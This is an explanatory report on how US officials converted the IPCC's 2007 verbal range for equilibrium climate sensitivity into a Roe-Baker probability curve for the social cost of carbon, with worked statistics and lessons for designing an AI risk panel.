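# From IPCC climate-sensitivity ranges to the US social cost of carbon, and what the procedure implies for an AI risk panel

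## Climate sensitivity, the social cost of carbon and US cost-benefit review

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present value, in dollars, of the future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide (CO2) in a given year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), US federal agencies began using SCC estimates in 2008 to count a regulation's climate effects alongside its other costs and benefits. One of the main inputs to the SCC, equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), is uncertain. ECS is the long-run rise in average global surface temperature after atmospheric CO2 doubles.

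In 2010, US officials on the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (the Working Group) took a verbal range for ECS from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The officials fitted a probability curve to the range and ran the curve through three economic models. Their central estimate of the social cost of carbon was $21 a ton.

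### From one ton to one dollar figure

Suppose a power plant emits one extra ton of CO2 in 2010. That ton slightly raises the concentration of CO2 in the air for years, which causes a little extra warming. How much depends on ECS. The warming causes damage year after year, for centuries. In its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon lists lower farm output, worse health, flooded property and lost ecosystem services. Analysts put each year's damage in dollars, scale it down to its value in 2010 and add up the years. The total is the SCC for 2010.

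Nobody can observe what a single ton does, so modellers run a simulation twice, once with a pulse of extra emissions and once without, and compare the damage in each year. The National Academies, in *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), lay out these steps, which come down to one formula:

SCC = sum over all years t of (damage in year t with the extra ton − damage in year t without it) / (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years since the emission and r is the discount rate. "Damage" is net of any gains to regions or industries that warming helps. Despite the name, the official US values are per metric ton of CO2, not of carbon. A value per ton of carbon would be 3.67 times as large, because a CO2 molecule weighs 3.67 times as much as its carbon atom.

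The baseline for ECS is the CO2 level before industrialisation, and twice that level is about 550 parts per million. If ECS is 3 °C and CO2 stays at 550 parts per million, the planet will be 3 °C warmer than it was before industrialisation after a century or two. The Working Group's definition leaves out the much slower changes in ice sheets and vegetation, which take many hundreds to thousands of years.

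An integrated assessment model is software that carries out the whole calculation, linking emissions, warming, economic damage and discounting. Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, three economists who took part in the US process, explain in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (2011) that "integrated" refers to the joining of science and economics. The Working Group used three such models. William Nordhaus first presented DICE in 1990, Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European decision-makers, and Richard Tol built FUND in the early 1990s, originally to study international transfers of capital in climate policy.

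All three models are small and crude compared with the ones climate scientists use. Other models treat the science in more detail but don't convert physical effects into money, which regulators need. In *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis*, the journal version of their account, Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton warn that the results depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to verify, such as how fast countries will grow and how quickly societies will adapt. ECS is a special case among these assumptions because the user of a small model enters it directly, so whoever chooses the value, or the spread of values, influences the result.

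### Discounting

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts scale future damage down to a present value. At a rate of 3 percent, $100 of damage a hundred years from now has a present value of 100 / 1.03^100, or about $5.20. This is because $5.20 invested today at 3 percent a year after inflation would grow to about $100 in a century, enough to pay for the damage.

At 7 percent, the same damage counts for about 12 cents today. US agencies traditionally apply both 3 and 7 percent under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. The difference is tolerable for a rule whose benefits arrive within ten years, since $100 of benefit ten years away is worth $74 today at 3 percent and $51 at 7 percent. Over a century, the two values differ by a factor of 45, and much of the damage from CO2 occurs at least that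 far in the future.

Economists disagree about where the discount rate should come from. Some infer it from people's behaviour, such as what they earn on savings. Others derive it from an ethical view of what the present owes the future. For the ethical view, the Working Group cites the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called it "ethically indefensible" to count later generations for less merely because they come later. The group relied mainly on market rates and admitted that there was no consensus.

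### Why agencies needed the number

US presidents have told agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981, when Ronald Reagan issued the first such order. McCabe (2026), a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recounts this history in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*. The order behind the SCC is the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which Bill Clinton signed in September 1993. It requires an agency to assess the costs and benefits of a planned rule, and allows the agency to adopt the rule "only upon a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. OMB reviews significant rules, including any likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The order still applies, as amended in February 2025 by EO 14215.

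Agencies must also consider effects that are hard to quantify, but an effect without a dollar value appears only in the text of the analysis and is left out of the total. The White House (2015) made this argument for the SCC, saying that without an estimate, officials could discuss CO2 in words but could not include it in the total. In January 2026 the EPA wrote that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of rules that cut ozone and fine particles. McCabe has the same worry about this decision, which in her view leaves officials with no clear way to weigh those benefits against the costs to industry.

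Until 2008, US agencies normally put no dollar value on cuts in CO2 emissions. That year the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because the department had not valued the rule's emissions cuts. The judges wrote that the value of such cuts "is certainly not zero".

Each agency then chose its own number. The Working Group later collected them, in 2006 or 2007 dollars per ton of CO2:

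| Analysis | Value | Whose damage |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, proposed rule, 2008 | $7, with a range of $0 to $14 | United States |
| Department of Energy, final rule, October 2008 | $0 to $20 | United States |
| EPA, advance notice on greenhouse gases, 2008 | $40 at a discount rate of about 3 percent, $68 at about 2 percent | World |
| Department of Transportation, final fuel economy rule for model year 2011 | $2 | United States |
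| The same fuel economy rule | $33, with a sensitivity test at $80 | World for the $33 |

Much of the spread comes from which damage each agency chose to count. A domestic value covers only damage inside US borders, while a global value covers damage worldwide. For a rule that avoids a million tons a year, the final fuel economy analysis alone would support a yearly benefit of $2 million, $33 million or $80 million. The Department of Energy's range still started at zero after the court's remark.

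### The Working Group and its interim values

In 2009 the Obama administration set up the Working Group to give all agencies one consistent set of values for the social cost of carbon. OMB and the Council of Economic Advisers convened and led it. The EPA and the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and the Treasury took part, as did four other White House offices: the Council on Environmental Quality, the National Economic Council, the Office of Energy and Climate Change, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

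The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later interviewed the participants. GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) found that the group was informal, made its key decisions by consensus and relied largely on existing studies and models. EPA staff did the calculations after the group agreed on the inputs. No rule required the group to keep a record of its meetings, though officials from OMB and the EPA told the auditors that the published document covered all the major issues. The auditors did not judge the quality of the work. The officials who chose how to interpret the IPCC's words worked for the government that would apply the result, and several came from agencies likely to use the estimates to justify their own rules.

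In 2009 the group did no new modelling and drew five interim values from published work: $55, $33, $19, $10 and $5 per ton emitted in 2007, in 2006 dollars. The $33 and $5 values were averages of published results from DICE, PAGE and FUND, at discount rates of about 3 and 5 percent respectively. The group then adjusted those two values for uncertainty about future interest rates, which gave $55 and $10. The $19 value was the midpoint between $5 and $33. All five rose by 3 percent a year, on the reasoning that each further ton does more harm as the climate warms.

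The Department of Energy was the first to use them, in an August 2009 efficiency standard for drinks vending machines. In a typical analysis like this one, an agency multiplies the tons of emissions a rule will avoid each year by the SCC for that year, then discounts the results to the present. This works when a rule barely changes total global emissions, because each ton then does about the same harm. The National Academies caution against using the numbers for a policy as large as a national carbon price.

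### Reading a lopsided distribution

For its 2010 values the Working Group wanted the models to reflect the uncertainty about ECS, and for that it needed a probability distribution. A probability distribution gives each possible value, or each range of values, a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A small example shows how it works. A builder looks back at twenty jobs and notes how many weeks late each one finished:

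| Weeks late | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the next job is like a random pick from these twenty, it has a 30 percent chance (6 in 20) of finishing two weeks late. Two weeks is the mode, or most common delay. The median, which is the middle value when the jobs are ordered by delay, is three weeks. The mean, or ordinary average, is four weeks (80 weeks of delay over 20 jobs). The 95th percentile is nine weeks, because 19 of the 20 jobs (95 percent) ran no more than nine weeks late.

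In a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, the mode, median and mean coincide. This one is skewed to the right, meaning that it has a long tail of high values, which raises the mean. If the worst job had run 37 weeks late instead of 17, the mean would have risen from 4 weeks to 5, but the mode, the median and even the 95th percentile would not have changed. A builder can ignore that job when quoting the typical delay, but has to include it when budgeting for all the delays.

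Estimates of ECS are skewed in the same direction, because the evidence rules out very low values more firmly than very high ones. The distribution that the Working Group eventually used has a mode of 2.34 °C, a median of 3.00 °C, a mean of 3.50 °C and a 95th percentile of 7.14 °C. A single estimate of climate sensitivity could therefore be the mode, the median or the mean.

The IPCC had not endorsed that curve or any other single curve. It had published a short verbal statement that ECS was "likely" to lie between 2 and 4.5 °C, and US officials supplied every step between that statement and the dollar value in the vending machine rule's successors. The designers of an international panel on AI risk have a practical reason to care how the statement became a number in a regulation, and which choices along the way changed the number most. If their panel calls some harm "likely", a regulator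 who must weigh costs against benefits may turn that word into a curve and then a dollar value, as the Working Group did with the IPCC's, whether or not the panel intended that use.

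## What the IPCC said about climate sensitivity in 2007

The verbal range for ECS comes from a passage in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (AR4), published in 2007. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon called the passage the "most authoritative statement" on the subject. Chris Hope found that climate sensitivity influenced the SCC in his PAGE model more than any other uncertain input, including the one for discounting, and the IPCC (2007) reprinted his ranking in its volume on impacts.

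The statement is short. In a box in the chapter on climate projections, the IPCC (2007) concluded that:

- ECS is likely to lie between 2 and 4.5 °C.
- Its most likely value is about 3 °C.
- It is very likely larger than 1.5 °C.
- Values substantially higher than 4.5 °C "still cannot be excluded", though they generally agree less well with observations and with indirect evidence of past climates.

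The IPCC defines "likely" and "very likely" numerically, but not "most likely value", which in statistics ordinarily means the mode. But AR4's Synthesis Report called the same 3 °C a "best estimate", which could equally be a median or a mean.

### The range since 1979

The range had been 1.5 to 4.5 °C for almost thirty years before AR4. It goes back to a 1979 report for the US National Research Council by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, and the IPCC repeated it in 1990, 1996 and 2001. Experts based it largely on the sensitivities of atmospheric models coupled to a very simple ocean. The 2001 report called the range "likely", but the IPCC explained in a footnote to AR4 that it had used the word loosely, without assigning a probability.

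In 2007 the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (AR4) raised the bottom of the climate sensitivity range by half a degree and left the top unchanged. It also gave a probability and a central value for the first time. The average across the main climate models had fallen from 3.8 °C in 1996 to 3.5 °C in 2001 and 3.26 °C in AR4.

So the 4.5 °C figure in AR4 dates from Charney's report. In its guidance for AR4 authors, the IPCC (2005) warned that estimates can become "anchored on previous versions" more than the evidence justifies. It is hard to say whether that happened here. The newer studies disagreed so much about the upper end that they gave no obvious replacement for 4.5 °C.

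### What "likely" means

The same guidance contains the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | more than 99 percent |
| Very likely | more than 90 percent |
| Likely | more than 66 percent |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 percent |
| Unlikely | less than 33 percent |
| Very unlikely | less than 10 percent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1 percent |

The IPCC told authors to treat the boundaries as "fuzzy". On this scale "likely" has a minimum probability but no maximum, so an outcome with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". On the 2001 scale "likely" had meant 66 to 90 percent. Russia asked the IPCC to restore the 2001 ranges, according to the IPCC's *Government Comments on the Final Draft of the SPM* (summary for policymakers).

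For ECS, the two likelihood terms come down to this:

P(ECS between 2 and 4.5) > 0.66, so P(ECS < 2) + P(ECS > 4.5) < 0.34

P(ECS > 1.5) > 0.90, so P(ECS < 1.5) < 0.10

Up to about a third of the probability may therefore lie outside the range, and the IPCC did not say how it divides between the two sides. Here are three invented ways of sharing out the probability, in percent, that all fit both conditions:

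| | Below 1.5 °C | 1.5 to 2 °C | 2 to 4.5 °C | Above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 | 8 | 85 | 5 |
| Roughly even | 5 | 12 | 67 | 16 |
| High-sided | 1 | 2 | 67 | 30 |

The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C is six times as large in the last row as in the first, and someone fitting a curve to the statement has even more freedom than that suggests. The statement includes a second marker on the low side, at 1.5 °C, which limits how far the curve can spread. It has no marker above 4.5 °C, so the 30 percent could all sit below 6 °C or stretch past 10 °C.

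The European Community raised part of this problem in comments to the IPCC before publication. It objected that "likely" could mean something close to 66 percent or close to 90 percent, and asked for "likely (66%)" in the text. It also read a figure in the draft chapter as showing a 66 percent interval centred on the median, which would put 17 percent on each side. AR4's Synthesis Report uses "likely" without a percentage. *Climate Sensitivity Estimated from Temperature Reconstructions of the Last Glacial Maximum* (2011) nevertheless describes 2 to 4.5 °C in its abstract as "the 66% probability range", which treats a minimum probability as an exact value.

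### How the authors reached the range

Nobody can measure ECS directly, so researchers infer it from other measurements. In a typical study, they used a fairly simple climate model to simulate the past century or so hundreds or thousands of times. Each run had different settings for ECS, for how quickly the ocean takes up heat and often for how much air pollution cools the planet. The researchers then compared the runs with the temperature record and gave more weight to those that matched it. They added up the weights to get a probability curve for ECS.

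This is a Bayesian method. The researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution for ECS before they look at the data, and then update it with the data. Most chose a uniform prior, which spreads the probability evenly over a range, often from 0 to 10 °C, as the IPCC notes in its chapter on observed climate change.

The IPCC compared the results in the same chapter. These are some of them, in °C:

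| Evidence | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, upper-air and deep-ocean temperatures, 20th century | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Surface air temperatures, 1856 to 1997 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Surface air temperature and ocean heat, 1860s to 1990s | 1.1 | no limit |
| Satellite measurements of the Earth's energy budget, 1985 to 1996 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| Northern Hemisphere temperatures before 1850 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
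| Tropical sea temperatures in the last ice age | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The low ends of the ranges lie within about a degree of each other, while the high ends run from 4.3 °C to no limit. Two of the teams that worked from modern temperature records also calculated the chance that ECS lay outside the old range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and got about 50 and 54 percent. The IPCC therefore needed other evidence to call the narrower range of 2 to 4.5 °C "likely".

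Some of the evidence came from past climates, but it was less consistent than the last row of the table suggests. A second team, Annan and colleagues, also studied the ice age and found a best fit of about 4.5 °C, with values above 6 °C unlikely. Their model could not produce a sensitivity below 4 °C, so their result could not test lower values. The IPCC attributed the disagreement between the teams partly to the effects of dust and vegetation, which Annan's team had left out, and partly to differences between the models. Volcanoes provided another check, because the planet cools briefly after a large eruption. Models with a sensitivity of around 3 °C reproduced that cooling best, though the eruptions could not rule out values above 4.5 °C either.

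The IPCC also looked at the big climate models. ECS in these models results from how each one handles clouds, water vapour, snow and so on, and is not set by hand. A normal (bell-shaped) curve fitted to the 18 models in AR4 gives a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C, which is very close to the range in the statement. If the IPCC had trusted that fit, it could have called the range "very likely". But it cautioned that the models were an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning whatever the world's modelling centres happened to have built, and that they might not cover the full uncertainty.

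Combining evidence should narrow the range, and two groups had tried it. Annan and Hargreaves combined evidence from 20th-century warming, volcanic eruptions and the ice age, and found a probability of less than 5 percent that ECS exceeds 4.5 °C. Hegerl and colleagues used late 20th-century warming as the prior for their study of earlier centuries, which narrowed the study's range from 1.2–8.6 °C to 1.5–6.2 °C. The IPCC accepted the principle but warned that such results may be overconfident unless the lines of evidence are independent. For example, if two studies rely on the same uncertain estimate of air pollution, the second adds less information than it seems to.

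The authors used their judgement to set the range. The chapter's summary describes it as "an expert assessment" that combines observations with the strength of the feedbacks in models. AR4 sets out the evidence at length but gives no formula for deriving 2 and 4.5 °C from the published curves.

### The 10 °C cut-off

To compare the published curves on one chart, the IPCC cut each of them off at 10 °C. It set the probability above that value to zero and scaled up the rest so that it again summed to one, a procedure called truncation. It did this because the original studies had used priors of different widths, and many had never considered values above 10 °C.

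Truncation lowers the upper percentiles of any curve that extends past the cut. Suppose a curve has 8 percent of its probability above 10 °C. Cutting it there leaves 92 percent, and the new 95th percentile is the temperature that was roughly the 87th percentile before (0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874). One curve in the comparison, by Frame and colleagues, had its 95th percentile at 11.8 °C before truncation. The IPCC chose 10 °C "for consistency" between studies and did not claim that the climate could not be more sensitive than that. The Working Group later ended its own curve at 10 °C too.

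### Why the upper end stayed open

Much of the difficulty in estimating climate sensitivity comes from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. They reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, so they have offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knew how much. If they offset a lot, the measured warming came from a small net push on the climate, so the climate must be very sensitive.

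Some round, invented numbers show why this affects the high end most. Say the planet has warmed by 0.75 °C, greenhouse gases have pushed with a strength of 3 units, and doubling CO2 would push with a strength of 4. Leave out the delay caused by the ocean. Then:

ECS = 4 × 0.75 / (3 − aerosol cooling)

If aerosols cancel 1.5 units, ECS is 2 °C. If they cancel 0.5 units, ECS is 1.2 °C, and if they cancel 2.5 units, it is 6 °C. So if the 1.5 figure is off by one unit, ECS is either 0.8 °C lower or 4 °C higher.

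Because the ocean absorbs heat slowly, a very sensitive climate takes longer to show its full warming, and in the early decades it looks much like a less sensitive one. More generally, the IPCC noted that most things scientists can observe change less with each further increase in ECS. A temperature record can distinguish an ECS of 1 °C from 3 °C fairly well, but it is much less useful for distinguishing 6 °C from 8 °C. Warming over decades is easier to estimate, and the IPCC gave both a lower and an upper limit for it. It judged that if CO2 rises by 1 percent a year, the warming reached when CO2 doubles is very likely above 1 °C and very unlikely above 3 °C.

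When the data are weak, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior from 0 to 10 °C initially gives 8 to 9 °C the same probability as 2 to 3 °C, and the data never fully correct this. The effect is starkest in the satellite study in the table, whose 5th to 95th percentile range was 1.0 to 4.1 °C with a prior that favoured low sensitivities and 1.2 to 14.2 °C with a uniform one. Frame and colleagues got an upper figure of 11.8 °C or 5.2 °C, depending on which quantity they gave the uniform prior, while the lower figure stayed at 1.2 °C. These upper limits depended partly on the choice of method, and the scientists had not agreed on which choice was right.

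### Why the authors gave a range and no curve

The guidance for AR4 did allow authors to give a full probability distribution. It lists six ways of expressing a finding. The first is a description of the factors involved, for cases where even the direction of change is unclear, and the last is a probability distribution, given as a graph, as its 5th and 95th percentiles, or both. The IPCC told authors to go as far along the list as they felt appropriate. For ECS, the authors stopped one step short and gave a likelihood in words.

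The IPCC explained in the technical summary that there was no well-established way to merge the individual results into a single distribution, given their different assumptions, and that the lack of strong constraints on high values "prevents the specification of a 95th percentile bound". It therefore also gave no very likely maximum for the long-run warming from a given level of greenhouse gases. For the equivalent of 550 parts per million of CO2, it gave a best estimate of 2.9 °C, a likely range of 1.9 to 4.4 °C and a very likely minimum of 1.5 °C.

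Averaging the curves also would not have corrected two errors in the studies behind them. Most studies ignored the possibility that their model had the wrong structure, which probably made their curves too narrow. But most also used only part of the evidence, which made their curves too wide. The IPCC named both errors but didn't try to calculate their net effect.

*Global Climate Projections* (Meehl, Stocker and colleagues, 2006), a draft of the chapter dated March 2006, already had the same range, the same most likely value and the same warning about high values. Governments commented on the final draft of the summary later, so the wording does not look like a late compromise with them.

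In 2010, an outside review by the InterAcademy Council recommended that IPCC authors give a traceable account of how they arrive at their likelihood ratings, and use formal surveys of expert opinion where practical. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the guidance for the next report encouraged authors to publish percentiles or whole distributions instead of likelihood terms when possible. The IPCC decided in July 2010 to write that guidance, five months after the Working Group published its own curve.

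## Fitting a probability curve to the IPCC's words

DICE, PAGE and FUND each require a single value for ECS, so the Working Group ran each model many times with values drawn from a probability curve. The IPCC had said only that ECS was likely between 2 and 4.5 °C, most likely about 3 °C and very likely above 1.5 °C, and many different curves fit that description.

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon consulted several of the IPCC chapter's lead authors, then picked four types of curve to try. One, the Roe-Baker distribution, comes from a climate paper by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker of the University of Washington. The other three, the log-normal, the gamma and the Weibull, are standard in statistics. The log-normal describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal curve. Statisticians often use the gamma for waiting times and the Weibull for the lifetimes of machine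 parts.

The group adjusted each curve until it met three constraints, all of which it attributed to the IPCC:

- The median is 3 °C.
- ECS has a two-thirds probability of lying between 2 and 4.5 °C.
- ECS has no chance of lying below 0 °C or above 10 °C.

Each curve has two adjustable numbers, which together set its position and width. The first two constraints determine both, so the group could only check afterwards whether the fitted curves satisfied the IPCC's remaining statement, that ECS is very likely above 1.5 °C.

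These are the group's results for the four fitted curves. The first two columns of figures are probabilities and the rest are in °C.

| Curve | Chance of ECS below 1.5 °C | Chance of ECS from 2 to 4.5 °C | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Mode | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | 0.013 | 0.667 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 5.86 | 7.14 |
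| Log-normal | 0.050 | 0.667 | 1.49 | 1.74 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 3.28 | 5.14 | 5.97 |
| Gamma | 0.070 | 0.667 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 2.65 | 3.00 | 3.19 | 4.93 | 5.59 |
| Weibull | 0.102 | 0.667 | 1.13 | 1.48 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 4.69 | 5.17 |

The curves agree where they are constrained and differ at the ends. The 95th percentile varies by 2 °C, and the chance of an ECS below 1.5 °C ranges from about 1 in 77 to 1 in 10. The Weibull curve narrowly violates the IPCC's statement that ECS is "very likely" above 1.5 °C, because it puts the chance at 89.8 percent and "very likely" means more than 90 percent.

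### The log-normal fit by hand

The log-normal curve is the easiest to check because 3 °C is 1.5 times 2 °C, and 4.5 °C is 1.5 times 3 °C. On a logarithmic scale, both ends of the IPCC's range are therefore the same distance from the median, ln 1.5, or 0.405.

In a normal curve, two-thirds of the probability lies within 0.967 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's spread. For the logarithm of ECS, it must be:

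0.405 / 0.967 = 0.419

The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Converting back from logarithms:

95th percentile of ECS = 3 × exp(1.645 × 0.419) = 5.98 °C

The group's table lists 5.97 °C. The calculation leaves out the cutoff at 10 °C, which makes little difference because only 0.2 percent of this curve lies above it.

### Where the Roe-Baker distribution comes from

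Warming changes the planet in ways that affect further warming. The air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt, so the surface reflects less sunlight. Clouds also change, and their effect is the hardest to predict. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) start from the warming that doubled CO2 would cause without any of these feedbacks, about 1.2 °C.

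The feedback factor f is the share of the total warming that the feedbacks supply. That gives a simple equation for ECS:

ECS = 1.2 + f × ECS, so ECS = 1.2 / (1 − f)

The feedbacks can also be thought of as adding warming in rounds. If f is 0.6, the first 1.2 °C of warming causes another 0.72 °C, which causes another 0.43 °C, and so on, for a total of 3 °C. If f is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the total has no limit. Roe and Baker call this runaway growth in their supplement, and the formula doesn't apply there.

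Here is what the formula gives for some values of f:

| Feedback factor f | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECS, °C | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.6, and it could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction. If f is really 0.4, ECS is 1 °C lower than the best estimate, but if f is 0.8, ECS is 3 °C higher. Symmetrical uncertainty about f therefore gives the probability distribution for ECS a long upper tail.

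Roe and Baker assumed that f follows a normal curve, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The probability density of ECS, meaning the probability per degree at a given value T, is then:

h(T) = [1.2 / (T² × s × √(2π))] × exp(−½ × [(1 − m − 1.2/T) / s]²)

The exponential and the s√(2π) come from the normal curve for f. The factor 1.2/T² is the rate at which f changes per degree of ECS. Raising ECS from 2 to 2.1 °C requires f to rise by 0.029, but raising it from 6 to 6.1 °C requires a rise of only 0.003, so much less of f's probability falls in the second interval.

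At high temperatures 1.2/T is close to zero, so the exponential part barely changes and the density falls roughly as 1/T². Doubling the temperature cuts the density to about a quarter. The density of a normal curve falls far faster, which is why people call the Roe-Baker tail fat.

### The Roe-Baker fit

To use this curve, the Working Group needed values for m and s, and it looked for the pair that would make the curve meet its three constraints. It could instead have taken the values from measurements of the feedbacks in climate models. Roe and Baker cite two such comparisons, one by Soden and Held with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and one by Colman with 0.70 and 0.14.

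A mean of about 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.184 come very close to its result. Because an ECS of 10 °C corresponds to f = 0.88, the curve for f has to stop there. The part above 0.88 holds 7.9 percent of the probability, and removing it leaves 92.1 percent. Half of what is left lies below f = 0.602, so the median ECS is about 3 °C. Ninety-five percent of it lies below f = 0.832, which gives a 95th percentile of about 7.1 °C. The full comparison looks like this:

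| | m = 0.62, s = 0.184, cut at f = 0.88 | Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that ECS is below 1.5 °C | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Chance that ECS is between 2 and 4.5 °C | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| 5th percentile | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| Mode | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Median | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Mean | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 90th percentile | 5.85 | 5.86 |
| 95th percentile | 7.13 | 7.14 |

The mean of f is the same as in Soden and Held's comparison, but the standard deviation is about 40 percent larger. With their standard deviation of 0.13 and the same cut, 78 percent of the probability would fall between 2 and 4.5 °C, and the 95th percentile would be 6.3 °C. That curve would also satisfy the IPCC's "likely". So the general shape of the Working Group's curve came from the physics, and its width came from how the group interpreted "likely".

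### Steps beyond the IPCC's wording

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of more than 66 percent. The Working Group used exactly two-thirds, which is about the lowest probability that qualifies and so gives the widest curve. Higher probabilities, such as 80 or 90 percent, also fit the IPCC's wording. With the log-normal fit, the 95th percentile is 6.0 °C if the range from 2 to 4.5 °C holds two-thirds of the probability, about 5.0 °C if it holds 80 percent, and 4.5 °C if it holds 90 percent.

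The group also had to decide what the IPCC meant by a "most likely value" of about 3 °C. In a footnote, the Working Group concedes that the phrase strictly refers to the mode, but says that in common usage it could also be the median or the mean. It tried all three with the Roe-Baker curve:

| Which value equals 3 °C | 95th percentile, °C |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 |
| Median | 7.1 |
| Mode | 8.6 |

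It chose the median, partly because 7.1 °C was closest to the published studies. It also argued that the curves in the IPCC's own comparison had an average median of 3.1 °C and an average mode of 2.3 °C, close to those of a Roe-Baker curve with its median at 3 °C. This is a fair reading of those curves, but the finished curve doesn't fit a literal reading of the IPCC's phrase. The curve's most probable value is 2.34 °C, and a narrow band around 3 °C gets about a fifth less probability than an equally narrow band around 2.34 °C.

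The Working Group also changed the meaning of the 10 °C limit. The IPCC had used it only to compare published curves, but the Working Group's curve gave zero probability to values above it.

Some limit was unavoidable, because a normal curve for f always gives some probability to f above 1, where the formula breaks down. With the fitted numbers, that probability is about 2 percent. Cutting the curve at f = 1 removes it, but ECS then has no finite mean, as Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) point out in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*. The density falls as 1/T², so the stretch from 20 to 40 °C adds about as much to the mean as the stretch from 10 to 20 °C, and so does every further doubling.

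The group therefore had to cut the curve off somewhere below f = 1, and the exact place affects the result. If the same curve for f ended at 1 instead of 0.88, the 95th percentile of ECS would be about 11 °C. Cutting it at 0.88 lowers that percentile by about 4 °C, though the same cut barely changes the log-normal curve.

At the low end, the IPCC gave more than a 90 percent chance that ECS exceeds 1.5 °C, while the probability under the Roe-Baker curve is almost 99 percent. An ECS below 1.5 °C requires f to be under 0.2, which is more than two standard deviations below the mean. The Working Group noted that its figure does not contradict "very likely", but admitted that the curve implies more certainty about low values than the IPCC expressed.

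The choice of curve also determined how much of the remaining third of the probability fell below the range and how much above it, which the IPCC had not specified. The log-normal curve puts about 17 percent on each side, while the Roe-Baker curve puts about 13 percent below 2 °C and 21 percent above 4.5 °C.

### Why the Working Group chose Roe-Baker

The group gave two reasons for its choice. One was that Roe-Baker was the only candidate with a basis in climate theory, while the other three were arbitrary functions that people use for their simplicity, convenience and general shape. It listed three assumptions behind the theory: warming without feedbacks is 1.2 °C, the feedbacks are proportional to the change in temperature, and the uncertainty about them follows a normal curve. It said that the first had widespread agreement and that the other two were common. (The document words the second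 one loosely. In the formula, the extra heating from the feedbacks is proportional to the temperature change, and f itself stays constant.)

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the theory explains why an upper tail is plausible but not how long it should be. The length depends on the third assumption, which Roe and Baker defended in their paper mainly as "commonplace" and convenient for the analysis.

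The other reason was the upper end of the curve. The IPCC had said that values substantially above 4.5 °C "still cannot be excluded", and the group thought Roe-Baker expressed this best. It compared 95th percentiles:

| Source | 95th percentile, °C |
|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | 7.1 |
| The other three candidates | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| 21 earlier studies, mean and median | 7.2 |
| Nine truncated curves in AR4, mean | 7.5 |
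| The same nine curves, median | 7.9 |

The match is close, but it isn't clear that this was the right target. The IPCC was judging all the evidence together, so a curve fitted to its statement should arguably be narrower than one from a typical single study, which used only part of the evidence. The Working Group acknowledged that the IPCC had made no quantitative judgement about the upper end.

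The group also compared the curves with the AR4 ranges only at the upper end. Five of the six ranges listed earlier begin between 1.0 and 1.2 °C, while the Roe-Baker curve has its 5th percentile at 1.72 °C. At the lower end, the Weibull curve, with a 5th percentile of 1.13 °C, would have fit best and Roe-Baker worst. A practical reason to give the upper end more weight is that the worst damage occurs there, but that is a policy reason, and the group presented its choice as a reading of the science.

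### The dispute over feedbacks

Other scientists had begun to criticise Roe and Baker's paper before the Working Group published its curve. The earliest exchange was about Roe and Baker's separate claim that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for ECS, because the chance of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C hardly changes when the uncertainty about f shrinks.

Hannart and colleagues accepted the formula but called this conclusion a "mathematical artifact". The chance of landing in a fixed interval is a poor measure of how wide a curve is. As a curve narrows, probability leaves the interval towards the middle while more arrives from the far tail. The effect is easy to reproduce with a mean f of 0.65 and a cut at f = 1:

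| | s = 0.20 | s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that ECS is between 4.5 and 8 °C | 19 percent | 18 percent |
| Chance that ECS is above 8 °C | 12 percent | 2 percent |
| Width of the middle half of the curve | 2.7 °C | 1.4 °C |

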